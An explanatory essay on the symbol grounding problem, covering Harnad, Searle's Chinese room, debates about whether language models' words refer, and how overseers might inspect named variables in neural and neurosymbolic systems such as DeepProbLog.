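# Symbol Grounding and the Inspection of Symbols Inside Learned Systems

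## What the symbol grounding problem is

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a system can mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who interpret them. A weather program may store the word "rain" and use it correctly in every forecast, yet the program would run exactly the same way if a programmer replaced the word with "X17" throughout. The word's meaning seems to come from the people who read the forecast. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in the late 1980s, and *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gave the classic statement of it and proposed a solution.

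Harnad wanted to know whether thinking could consist of manipulating symbols, as many psychologists and computer scientists then believed. The problem also arises in practice for overseers, here meaning people who inspect a learned system to decide whether to trust it. An overseer who finds an internal variable labeled "pedestrian" has to ask whether anything besides the label connects that variable with pedestrians.

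### Symbol systems and neural networks

Harnad defines a symbol system by eight conditions. Three describe its materials. A symbol system consists of physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, and their shapes are arbitrary, just as the mark "7" doesn't resemble seven things. Explicit rules govern the tokens, and the rules themselves consist of tokens. Four more conditions describe how the rules work. The rules operate only on the tokens' shapes, not their meanings, and they combine simple tokens into composite strings, which they can take apart and recombine. Under the last condition, the system as a whole must be systematically interpretable, so that its strings can stand for objects or describe states of affairs.

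Column addition illustrates most of this. A child adding 27 and 15 looks up the sum of 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and gets 42. The child can do this by recognising the shapes of the digits and following the procedure, without thinking about quantities. Yet every line of the working makes sense as a statement about quantities, and so does every other sum the procedure could produce.

Harnad insists on all eight conditions because almost anything can be interpreted as following rules. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the rule is not written anywhere inside it, and no part of it could recombine the rule's pieces into a different rule. Harnad records an objection from Paul Kube that requiring explicit rules made of tokens may be too strict, since it could exclude some kinds of Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.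 Engineers today often use "symbol" more loosely, for any internal variable of a network that people have given a name, whether or not the network combines it with others by explicit rules.

A neural network, by contrast, consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a number based on the sum. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is called the layer's activation. If the input is a photograph of a horse, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, the layers in between produce activations that may contain thousands of numbers, and the last layer might produce 0.9 for "horse" and 0.1 for "donkey". A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person. It compares the network's output with the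 desired output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples.

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It receives the text as a sequence of tokens. A token here is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary, a narrower sense of the term than Harnad's. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these through its layers, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

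Harnad denies that neural networks are symbol systems. An observer can attach meanings to their internal states, but their patterns of connection do not decompose and recombine under a formal syntax, so networks lack the composite strings and systematic interpretation that his definition requires. He takes this point from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who considered it a serious defect of networks. He thinks that simulating a network on an ordinary computer does not make the network a symbol system, just as simulating silicon does not make silicon's properties computational. In a footnote he is less sure, conceding that if simulated networks can do everything that physical ones can, then networks may just be a special family of symbolic programs. That concession matters more now than it did in 1990, because nearly all the networks in use run as programs on digital computers.

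### The Chinese room and the dictionary

Harnad introduces the problem through two thought experiments, the first borrowed from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a person says no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's program could give the same sort of answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

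Searle imagines himself in the computer's position. He sits in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, and receives a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating the two, and a third, with further rules for which Chinese characters to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the characters he returns answers, but he does not know this. He identifies the characters entirely by their shapes, which is all that "formal" means in his argument. In a later version, in Scientific American (1990), a typical rule is to take one squiggle from the first basket and put it next to a different squiggle from the second. With good enough rules and enough practice, he gives answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese.

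Searle's Chinese Room argument is directed against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes the argument in two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The argument concludes that strong AI is false.

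Of the many replies to the argument, two bear on grounding. According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to. Some philosophers object that a second mind might exist in the same head without the first one knowing, much as in multiple personality. Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and propose putting it inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the camera would only send him more symbols. He would match those by shape too, without knowing that some came from a camera or that some of his replies moved a leg.

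Harnad sides with Searle against the systems reply. He concludes from the Chinese room that its symbols, like those in a book, have meaning only in the heads of their readers. Even someone who thinks that the whole room understands still has to explain how the Chinese word for "hamburger" comes to be about hamburgers, and the rule book contains no such explanation.

In Harnad's own thought experiment, which drops the question of who understands, someone must learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains one string of characters with other strings, and looking those up leads to more strings. Harnad calls this version difficult, but it is not hopeless, because cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes under similar conditions. They succeed because they already have a first language and experience of the world, which lets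 them guess what an ancient people or an enemy government was likely to be writing about.

Now suppose that the learner must learn Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary. The learner would have nothing to base a guess on. Harnad thinks this version of the task is impossible, and he regards it as the real situation of any purely symbolic model of the mind. He adds in a footnote that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help the learner.

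That footnote comes close to describing a language model trained on text alone, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accordingly treats the grounding problem for such models as analogous to Harnad's original one. The dictionary argument would not have led anyone to expect these models to perform as well as they do. Harnad concedes this in *Language Writ Large* (2024), and looks for an explanation in helpful regularities of language itself that emerge when a model trains on enough of it. He still maintains that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, meaning that its words are not connected through sensing and acting to the things they refer to. These positions are consistent, because the dictionary argument may still be right that text alone leaves words unconnected to things, even though it poorly predicted how well a system can use words after seeing enough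 of them.

### From horses to zebras

The standard answer in 1990, which Harnad attributes to Fodor among others, was that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the symbol system to the world "in the right way". Many of its proponents pictured a self-contained reasoning module with a camera plugged into it. Harnad objects that picking out the objects to which symbols refer is most of what a mind has to do, so a theory that leaves this to the peripherals omits the hard part. Searle also denies that attaching a camera to a finished symbol system is enough. Harnad proposes building the symbols up from the senses instead.

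Harnad begins with two human abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination is judging whether two things are the same or different, and how different. Identification is giving one name to a whole class of things and withholding it from everything else. Someone at a stable discriminates when they see that two horses differ, which they can do without knowing what either animal is. They identify the animals when they call both of them horses and the one in the next stall a mule.

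Harnad proposes iconic representations to explain discrimination. An icon is an internal copy of the pattern that an object casts on a sense organ, and it preserves the pattern's shape, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. The system compares two horses by superimposing their icons and registering how much they differ. This process needs no inner observer to look at the icons.

Icons are no use for identification, because a horse casts an endless variety of shapes as it moves, and these blend continuously into the shapes that mules and donkeys cast. The system needs a more selective representation, which Harnad calls categorical. It keeps only the icon's invariant features, those that reliably distinguish members of the category from the nonmembers they could be confused with. Which features qualify depends on the alternatives. A detector that only has to tell horses from giraffes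 could use neck length, but that feature would not separate horses from mules. Some categorical representations may be innate, but evolution could hardly have provided for every category people need, so Harnad expects that most are learned.

A name can now attach to the category. The sound or mark "horse" is arbitrary, but a chain of causes connects it to horses, running from the animal through the eye to the detector and then to the name, so no interpreter has to supply the link. Harnad does not yet count the name as a symbol, however. He calls a set of such names an inert taxonomy. A system that produces "horse" whenever a horse appears has not said "this is a horse", because it has no working equivalent of "this" or "is" and cannot use the name in any other combination.

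The names become symbols once the system can string them together into statements about which categories belong to which. Harnad's example is the zebra. Suppose that a system has learned from experience to identify horses, and separately to identify stripes. It then receives the description

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

and nothing else. It has never seen a zebra. When one appears, the horse detector responds, the stripe detector responds, and the description tells the system which name goes with that combination. "Zebra" has no detector of its own. It inherits its grounding from the two names in its description, and it can pass the grounding on to further descriptions in which it appears. Harnad notes that the Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" happens to have the same form, since the character combines those for "horse" and "striped". To the learner who had only the dictionary, that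 entry was one more string of shapes. It becomes informative to anyone who can already pick out horses and stripes.

Harnad knows that the example is a simplification. The system also needs logical words such as "not" and "all", which he simply adds to the stock. He claims only that some set of names must connect directly to the senses, and "horse" may not be one of them. He does not discuss a problem with the ampersand. A brown horse in front of a striped awning would set off both detectors, and nothing in the description requires the stripes to be on the horse. The features behind a name can also be revised. People may have first applied "gold" to shiny yellow metal, then discovered fool's gold and had to look for better features, while the word went on referring to what they had been trying to pick out all along.

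Harnad still has to explain how the system finds the invariant features. He proposes neural networks for this, because they are good at learning patterns from examples. A network receives icons with feedback about their correct names, and it adjusts its weights until its response depends mostly on the features that reliably go with each name. The result is provisional, because the network has learned to resolve only the confusions that have come up so far.

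This division of labour makes up for a weakness in each part. A pure symbol system can form and transform descriptions, but nothing connects its symbols to things, while a pure network connects names to things but cannot compose them. Modern neurosymbolic predictors have much the same structure, in which a network turns raw input into named concepts and the system applies a logical rule to them.

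Many philosophers objected to the idea of invariant features because Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of games had persuaded them that the members of an everyday category need not have any single feature in common. Fodor took this as a reason to think that concepts must be innate. Harnad replies that people successfully sort horses from other animals by looking, so there must be something in the sensory pattern for them to go by. He suggests that nobody had found it because nobody had searched properly, and that introspection is the wrong way to search. The later success of image classifiers partly supports him, since networks learn to sort photographs of animals very well from labelled examples. But a network that scores well on photographs of horses may have learned features of the places where people photograph them, rather than features of the horses themselves.

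### Two tests and a warning

Harnad proposes two tests for whether an interpretation of a system's symbols belongs to the system itself. The formal test is whether the system meets the eight conditions for being a symbol system. The behavioural test is whether it can tell apart, name and describe all the objects and situations its symbols stand for. A payroll program can pass the formal test, but it fails the behavioural test because it cannot recognise the employees its symbols stand for. An image classifier that labels horses can do some of what the behavioural test requires, but it fails the formal test because its labels do not combine. Harnad argues that if a system passes both tests, its interactions with the world fix what its symbols mean, regardless of how anyone interprets them. He does not claim that such a system would have subjective experience of meaning, only that if its abilities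 were on a human scale, it would be as close to that as anyone could hope to get.

The behavioural test is the harder one to apply because it covers everything the symbols refer to. An examiner cannot show a system every horse, only a sample, and the features the system relies on may hold within that sample but fail outside it. Other researchers have since proposed different criteria for grounding, some of them stricter.

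Harnad also warns against crediting a program with meanings that its observers supply. His example is a program that describes events in a visual scene and answers sensible questions about who did what and why, but turns out not to "know" that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Harnad thinks this mistake is too strange to be a gap in the program's knowledge. He takes it to show that the program never had any knowledge, and that the programmer had been reading his own understanding of telephones into its words. Adding a rule about telephones only postpones the next such failure. Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, compares the habit to reading tea leaves, where a person projects an interpretation onto the leaves and, when asked to justify it, reads off more of the same interpretation.

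He suggests, half seriously, that programmers should work in Chinese code so that English words cannot mislead them. An overseer can do something similar with any system that has named variables, by replacing a name such as "pedestrian" with a meaningless string. The overseer can then see how much evidence there is, apart from the name, that the variable has to do with pedestrians.

Not every AI system needs grounded symbols. In another footnote, Harnad says that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for cognitive modelling, which tries to explain how minds work, and not for AI in general. An automated dictionary that does its job with ungrounded symbols needs nothing more. He does expect grounding to improve performance, particularly in robotics and machine vision. An overseer has a different reason to care about grounding. A dictionary's user supplies the meanings and notices when a definition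 makes no sense. But someone who relies on a variable called "pedestrian" to judge whether a car is safe is trusting the car's own machinery to keep that variable connected to actual pedestrians, usually with nobody watching.

### Grounded and still unreadable

A system that passed both of Harnad's tests might still be of little help to this overseer. Grounding is a relation between a system and the world, but the overseer needs to be able to look inside the system and understand what is there. A system can have either property without the other. The scene-describing program was easy to read because its internal vocabulary was English, yet on Harnad's account it was not grounded at all. A trained horse detector may be grounded but hard to read, because it responds to horses through weights and activations that carry no labels.

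Harnad's theory gives no reason to expect that people will be able to interpret the features a network learns. He left the task of finding invariant features to a learning algorithm, and he believed that people cannot discover those features by introspection. If people cannot say which features they use to recognise a horse, they have no ready-made list to compare with the contents of a network. An overseer can read the name "horse", which appears only at the end of the process, and the symbol strings built from it, but will find long lists of numbers in the earlier stages, where the system determines what counts as a horse. Harnad's formal test concerns how symbols combine, and his behavioural test concerns what the system can do with the objects in front of it, so neither requires anyone to interpret those numbers.

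## Deciding what would count as a grounded symbol

A language model trained only on text could not pick out a horse, so its word "horse" is not grounded by Harnad's behavioural test. Other philosophers and computer scientists have proposed different criteria, and the same word in the same model meets some of them. An overseer told that a system's symbols are grounded therefore has to ask by which criterion, and whether a system that meets it is any safer to rely on.

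### Meaning supplied from outside

The strictest criterion, the zero semantical commitment condition, requires that a solution not presuppose the meaning it sets out to explain. A designer may not build meanings into the system in advance, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings later. The system may use its own senses, actions and computing abilities. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set out this condition in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), where they reviewed fifteen years of proposed solutions and concluded that none of them met it.

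Few systems could meet this standard. The network in Harnad's scheme, for example, learns to name horses by getting feedback on the correct names from someone who already knows what "horse" means. A language model is even further from meeting it, because people who knew what they meant wrote the text it learned from.

The condition makes sense in an inquiry into how meaning could first arise, but it is a poor guide to whether a symbol is reliable. A pedestrian detector trained on a million labelled photographs fails the condition even if it never misses a pedestrian, while a robot that invented its own categories might pass even if it divided up the street in useless ways.

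### Whether text alone can supply meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Rhee (2026) explains their terms in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Form is anything observable about language, such as ink marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

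They supported the argument with a thought experiment, which the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell with some changes in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its replies may satisfy them, but its signal for "coconut" seems to be connected to coconuts only in the minds of the people reading it.

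Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version the castaways may never notice the switch. The conclusion about meaning still holds, because if the octopus's signals lack meaning, predicting the next signal more accurately will not give them any.

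Some philosophers answer the octopus example by arguing that what a word refers to depends more on the word's history than on anything in the speaker's head. Most people who use the name "Peano" never met the mathematician and know little about him, but they still refer to him because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. Rhee describes two arguments that extend this idea to language models. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that the strings in a model's training data are more than bare strings, because they come with a history of people using them to refer to things. Steffen Koch (2025) argues that proper names and certain other terms in the text a model generates can inherit their reference through the same kind of chain.

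On this view even the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts, depending on what it takes to join the chain. A child who repeats "Peano" after a teacher has joined it, but a tape recorder that plays the lesson back presumably has not. Saul Kripke, whose account of names Koch follows, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. If so, a model joins the chain only if it has something like intentions, which brings back much of Bender and Koller's worry.

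### How few words need direct grounding

Harnad accepts that words can get their meaning from other words, as "zebra" does in his own scheme. In *Vector Grounding?*, a post on his blog, he says this indirect grounding gives language its immense communicative power. He also describes ChatGPT as a sightless statistical parrot with a bellyful of other people's words. His complaint, as with the Chinese dictionary, is that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down".

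This raises the question of how many words a learner has to connect directly to the world before definitions can supply the rest. Philippe Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues in Harnad's group (2016), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, answered it by treating a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. A toy dictionary shows the method. Suppose it has five entries and that the learner already has the small linking words:

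- hot: not cold
- cold: not hot
- fire: something hot
- ice: something cold
- ember: a bit of a fire

The procedure first removes words that no other definition uses. It removes "ice" and "ember", then "fire", which only the definition of "ember" used. "Hot" and "cold" remain because each defines the other. A learner who has felt cold can work out "hot", then "fire" and "ember", and can work out "ice" from "cold". Grounding either "hot" or "cold" is therefore enough to learn the other four words.

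In real dictionaries, the first step left a "kernel" of about 10 per cent of the words. The smallest set that could define all the others was about 1 per cent of the dictionary, or some 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000. Every dictionary had a huge number of such sets, so there is no particular list of words that a mind must learn from experience. The result assumes that a definition passes on everything that matters about a word. Dictionary definitions rarely do. For example, someone who knew a mule only as the offspring of a donkey and a horse might still mistake one for a pony. The 1 per cent figure is therefore best taken as a lower limit on what a learner would need.

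The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Syntax, Semantics and Symbol Grounding, Simplified* (2020). He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. The book is nearly useless until someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English, which serves as a key to the whole encyclopaedia. No key that short could work for a random text of the same length as the encyclopaedia, because a key that turned random text into truths about the world would have to contain those truths itself. The short key works for the encyclopaedia because the encyclopaedia's author was describing the world the reader also lives in.

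Even without a key, the patterns in a text give some evidence of what its words mean. In Armstrong's example, a reader suspects that "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and that "snark" means "fur". If, according to the text, a gavagai almost always has snark, "rabbit" becomes much more likely. A language model has far more of this kind of evidence than any codebreaker. Harnad could accept all of this and still object that the reader already knows what fur is.

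### Five kinds of grounding

People disagree partly because they use "grounding" for different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. In referential grounding, a representation connects to the thing in the world it is about, as "Paris" connects to the city. In sensorimotor grounding, it connects to other representations that come from sensing and moving, as "football" might connect to the feel of a kick and the look of a pitch. Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they are talking about the same thing. Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information, as in MYCIN, an early medical program that checked patients' symptoms against a base of rules about blood infections.

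Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations to each other without explaining how any of them comes to be about something in the world. They object to Harnad's own solution for the same reason: linking the name "horse" to a stored image of a horse does not explain what makes the image about horses. Harnad can reply that the image is an effect of real horses on the eye, so the name is connected to the animal. He and his critics then agree that a word has to connect to its referent, but disagree about whether the system's own senses have to make the connection.

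To show that rich sensory data would not settle the question of grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. Engineers fit it to millions of people at birth and train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds of experience. The network would thoroughly link words to sights, sounds and movements. But it would have learned entirely from records of other people's interactions with the world, much as a language model learns from their writing.

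On this account, a representation refers because of both its causes and its history. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it represents fire only if a system uses it for that information. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which the system's history makes possible. Certain neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, which gives them a function that they can fail to perform. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

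Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model can meet both conditions. Its causal link to the world runs through the people who wrote its training text, but many of our own links to the world also run through other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still talk about it. The condition about history is harder to meet, because the model's immediate training objective is to predict the next token, and it can succeed or fail at that regardless of how the world is.

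Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to adjust a model after it has learned to predict text. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them by criteria that usually include truthfulness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and the developers then train the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model gains the further function of saying true things. On their account, a false statement is a failure to perform that function, so the model's outputs can misrepresent the world and therefore can refer to it. The model can have this function without being accurate, just as an animal that often flees from harmless noises still has an alarm response whose function is to detect predators.

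The weak point is the assumption that ranking selects for true answers. Raters favor answers they believe, and the second network rewards answers it predicts they will prefer. If raters share a misconception, the training rewards it. One could equally say that the model has acquired the job of producing answers that raters approve of, in which case a popular falsehood would be a success. The training also acts on whole answers, so an overseer cannot tell from it alone which internal variable, if any, has the job of representing pedestrians.

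On this account, CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, fails to refer because its training gave it no function that depended on how the world is. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never feed back into the language model, so the robot's body does not help ground the model's words. An agent trained in a simulated room does count as grounded, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière. It learned that an unfamiliar object was called "a dax" and earned rewards for picking up the right one. They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that the kind of learning matters more. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved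 for language models.

### Borrowed meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person writes a prompt, the model produces a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string. Writing *h* for the person's situation, they count the model as sound when

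P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

This means that every claim the person gets from the model is among the claims that the person could have got from the texts.

The condition measures whether the sources support an answer, not whether the answer is true. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the customer support chatbot of the payments company Klarna how to write some Python code and gets correct advice. They count this as a failure because the company's support documents contain nothing about Python, whereas a model that made no claims would pass.

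Floridi and colleagues base their case against grounding on a different part of the framework, an arrow that represents experience and runs directly from the person to the world. The model's route has no such arrow. The model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, and a human reader turns its output back into a claim about Paris. The diagram makes this difference easy to see but cannot prove that it matters, since Floridi and colleagues decided which arrows to draw.

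Floridi and colleagues reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if some state inside a model tracks a feature of the world, it does so because people had already connected their words to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this dependence and consider it harmless, because ordinary speakers rely on other people in the same way for the meaning of "uranium". The two sides largely agree on how the model came by its words, but disagree about whether a connection first made by other people can become the model's own. Floridi and colleagues think it cannot, because a speaker also needs experience of the world and a place in a community where others can demand reasons and hold the speaker responsible. They do not think that adjusting weights after a reward amounts to accepting a reason.

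Floridi and colleagues do not think cameras and robot arms are enough either. They argue that current systems process digital representations of sensor data and have no experience of what the sensors pick up. But human vision also begins with signals from the eye, so the argument depends heavily on the word "experience". They leave open whether a much richer connection between senses and action could one day be enough. An overseer could measure every variable in a system and still not know whether it had experience in this sense.

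Rhee takes a middle position by questioning whether reference is a single link from a word to a thing. Since nobody can look inside another person's head to check what "Paris" is attached to, people judge whether someone is referring to Paris by whether they can answer questions about the city, tell it apart from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and carry on a conversation about it. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. People have different profiles for Paris, built from holidays, maps or history lessons, but they understand one another because their profiles overlap enough.

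Human writing preserves traces of these profiles, and Rhee argues that training turns the traces into numerical patterns that guide what a model says. A model that completes "The Louvre is located in" with "Paris", and does not confuse the French city with the one in Texas, has selected the right profile for the context. Rhee concludes that language models may have a derivative form of reference, without human understanding or perception. An overseer can test a model with such prompts, but a system could answer them well by means that have little in common with a human profile. If Rhee is right that a profile is spread over many numbers and changes with context, inspection is also harder, because an overseer will not find a single variable that means "Paris".

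### A definition that can be measured

In *Bridging Syntax and Semantics, Empirically*, Armstrong's working definition is that an internal variable is a symbol for a quantity, across a stated set of environments, if knowing the variable lets one predict the quantity well in those environments. He suggests measuring this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The definition leaves aside experience, intention and the history of words.

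His example is a network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output might stand for "cat" or for "black", and the training pictures give no way to tell which. To see what happens when the pictures change, suppose the output switches on for black fur and off for white fur, and an examiner tests it on three sets of 100 animals.

| Animals in the set | Correct guesses of "black" from the variable | Correct guesses of "cat" from the variable | Information about "cat" |
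|---|---|---|---|
| 50 black cats, 50 white dogs | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 40 black cats, 10 white cats, 40 white dogs, 10 black dogs | 100% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 25 black cats, 25 white cats, 25 white dogs, 25 black dogs | 100% | 50% | 0 bits |

Half the animals in every set are cats, so an examiner who has not seen the variable has one bit of uncertainty about whether the next animal is a cat. In the first set, seeing the variable removes all of that uncertainty. In the second, an animal that switches the variable on has an 80 per cent chance of being a cat, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the variable removes 0.28 bits. In the third, it removes none. The network is the same in every set, but its variable is a perfect symbol for "cat" in the first and not a symbol for "cat" in the third.

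This is useful to an overseer because it makes a claim of grounding falsifiable. Someone who says that a variable means "pedestrian" has to say in which environments it does, and a critic can challenge the claim with cases such as a street at night or a person in a wheelchair. Armstrong applies the same reasoning to a thermostat. In ordinary rooms, its internal state predicts the temperature well. If the sun shines on its thermometer or someone swaps its input wire, the state predicts the current in the wire much better than the temperature, so "current" becomes the better name. A person would move the thermometer into the shade, but a clever enough adversary could deceive the person too, so Armstrong does not expect any symbol to stay grounded in every environment.

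The definition is also very permissive. It would make smoke inside the system a symbol for fire, even if the system did nothing with it. It also doesn't allow for a symbol that is consistently wrong. If the variable in the example switched on for white fur and off for black, every figure in the table would stay the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière added history to their account to explain how a representation can be mistaken, but Armstrong's definition includes nothing similar. The overseer must also first pick out a variable to test, which is easy in a thermostat but difficult in a network whose layers produce thousands of numbers.

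The definition doesn't give a single answer for a whole language model, because each internal variable may or may not predict some feature of the world. Experiments would have to find out which ones do. Armstrong made a broader claim in 2020, writing that the symbols of the GPT models were almost certainly ungrounded. He reasoned that a model can predict human text by learning how people write, without modelling the world they write about, and he expected such models to level off near the best human ability. His argument assumes that nothing pushes the model to learn more than that, and he listed reinforcement learning and human rankings of outputs among the things that could. Developers now commonly use both, so his argument applies much less clearly to the models people use than to models trained only to predict text.

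### Three questions for an overseer

It helps an overseer to divide the claim that a symbol is grounded and open to inspection into the questions of whether the symbol tracks its category, whether a person can read it, and whether the system acts on it. Armstrong's definition addresses tracking, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirement that a system use the information it carries comes close to addressing action. Neither the newer criteria nor Harnad's tests cover whether a person can read the symbol.

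The first of three hypothetical self-driving cars has a symbol for pedestrians, a pattern of activation that appears whenever a pedestrian is near the road, and the car brakes in response. No person can read the symbol, because nobody has found the pattern among the thousands of numbers around it.

The second car has a variable called "pedestrian" that drives a warning light on the dashboard. The light is right in every condition the engineers have tried, and anyone can understand it. However, another part of the network controls the brakes, so an overseer who watched the light would learn a lot about the street but very little about what the car was going to do. The overseer could test whether the variable affects the brakes by switching it on by hand on an empty road and seeing whether the car slowed down.

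In the third car, the variable "pedestrian" does control the brakes, through a rule that any engineer can follow. But the network learned from photographs in which people were nearly always on marked crossings, so the variable responds to the painted stripes. The car stops at empty crossings and drives on towards someone stepping out between parked vans. The overseer can easily read the symbol, and the car always acts on it, even though it is wrong in both cases.

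An observer can also answer the questions about tracking and reading well and still be wrong about what is inside the system. Armstrong describes an agent that feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer who treats the combination as one symbol, "cold", can use it to predict the temperature correctly. But the agent may have no symbol for cold, only one for fear and one for disgust. The observer might then expect the agent to put on a coat, and it might run away instead.

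## Building named symbols into a network

An engineer can decide before training that the network will have a variable called "pedestrian" and make the car's decisions depend on it, rather than search a finished network for a pattern that tracks pedestrians. The result is a neurosymbolic predictor, in which a logical rule works on the concepts that a network detects, much as in Harnad's zebra scheme. However, the detectors in a neurosymbolic predictor usually get no feedback on the correct names, which Harnad's detectors learned from.

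### Concepts, a rule and an answer

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the construction with a simplified driving task. The input is a dashcam image and the answer is "stop" or "go". The builder first chooses the concepts, which here include whether the image contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light. The builder then writes the rule:

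stop ⇔ pedestrian ∨ red light

The car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Nobody could write this rule in terms of pixels, so the system also needs a concept extractor, a neural network that takes the image and gives each concept a probability. For one image it might output 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.9 for "red light". An inference layer then combines these numbers with the rule to produce the answer.

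The builder could train the extractor on images where people had marked every pedestrian and every light. Marconato and colleagues note that such labels are expensive, so most builders supply only the correct final answer. For a car, a log of when human drivers stopped might provide that answer almost for free. Training then rewards any concept values that lead to the right decision, and "pedestrian" is only a name the builder gave to one of the network's outputs.

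Building named symbols into a network can work well. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) trained a system on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. They labelled each pair with its sum but did not label the individual digits. The system already had the rule for addition, and it learned to read the digits because reading them correctly produced the correct sums. On the same task, *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) reports about 97 per cent accuracy on individual digits, also learned only from sums.

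### Probabilistic predictors

DeepProbLog belongs to a family of designs that treat the extractor's outputs as probabilities and reason with them exactly. The probability of an answer *y* for an image *x* is

P(*y* | *x*) = (1/*Z*) Σ_c 1[*c* and *y* obey the rule] · P(*c* | *x*)

Here *c* is one complete assignment of values to the concepts. The bracketed term equals 1 if the assignment and the answer together obey the rule and 0 if they do not, and *Z* makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of all the situations in which the rule allows that answer. If the two driving concepts are independent, there are four situations:

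| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92. The car goes only when both concepts are absent, so 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92 is a quicker way to get the same result.

Independence is a simplification, because people tend to cross when the cars have a red light. If pedestrians appeared only at red lights, the probability of "stop" would be 0.9. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) stresses that independence is a choice made in particular models. DeepProbLog, for example, can represent two concepts as effects of a shared cause.

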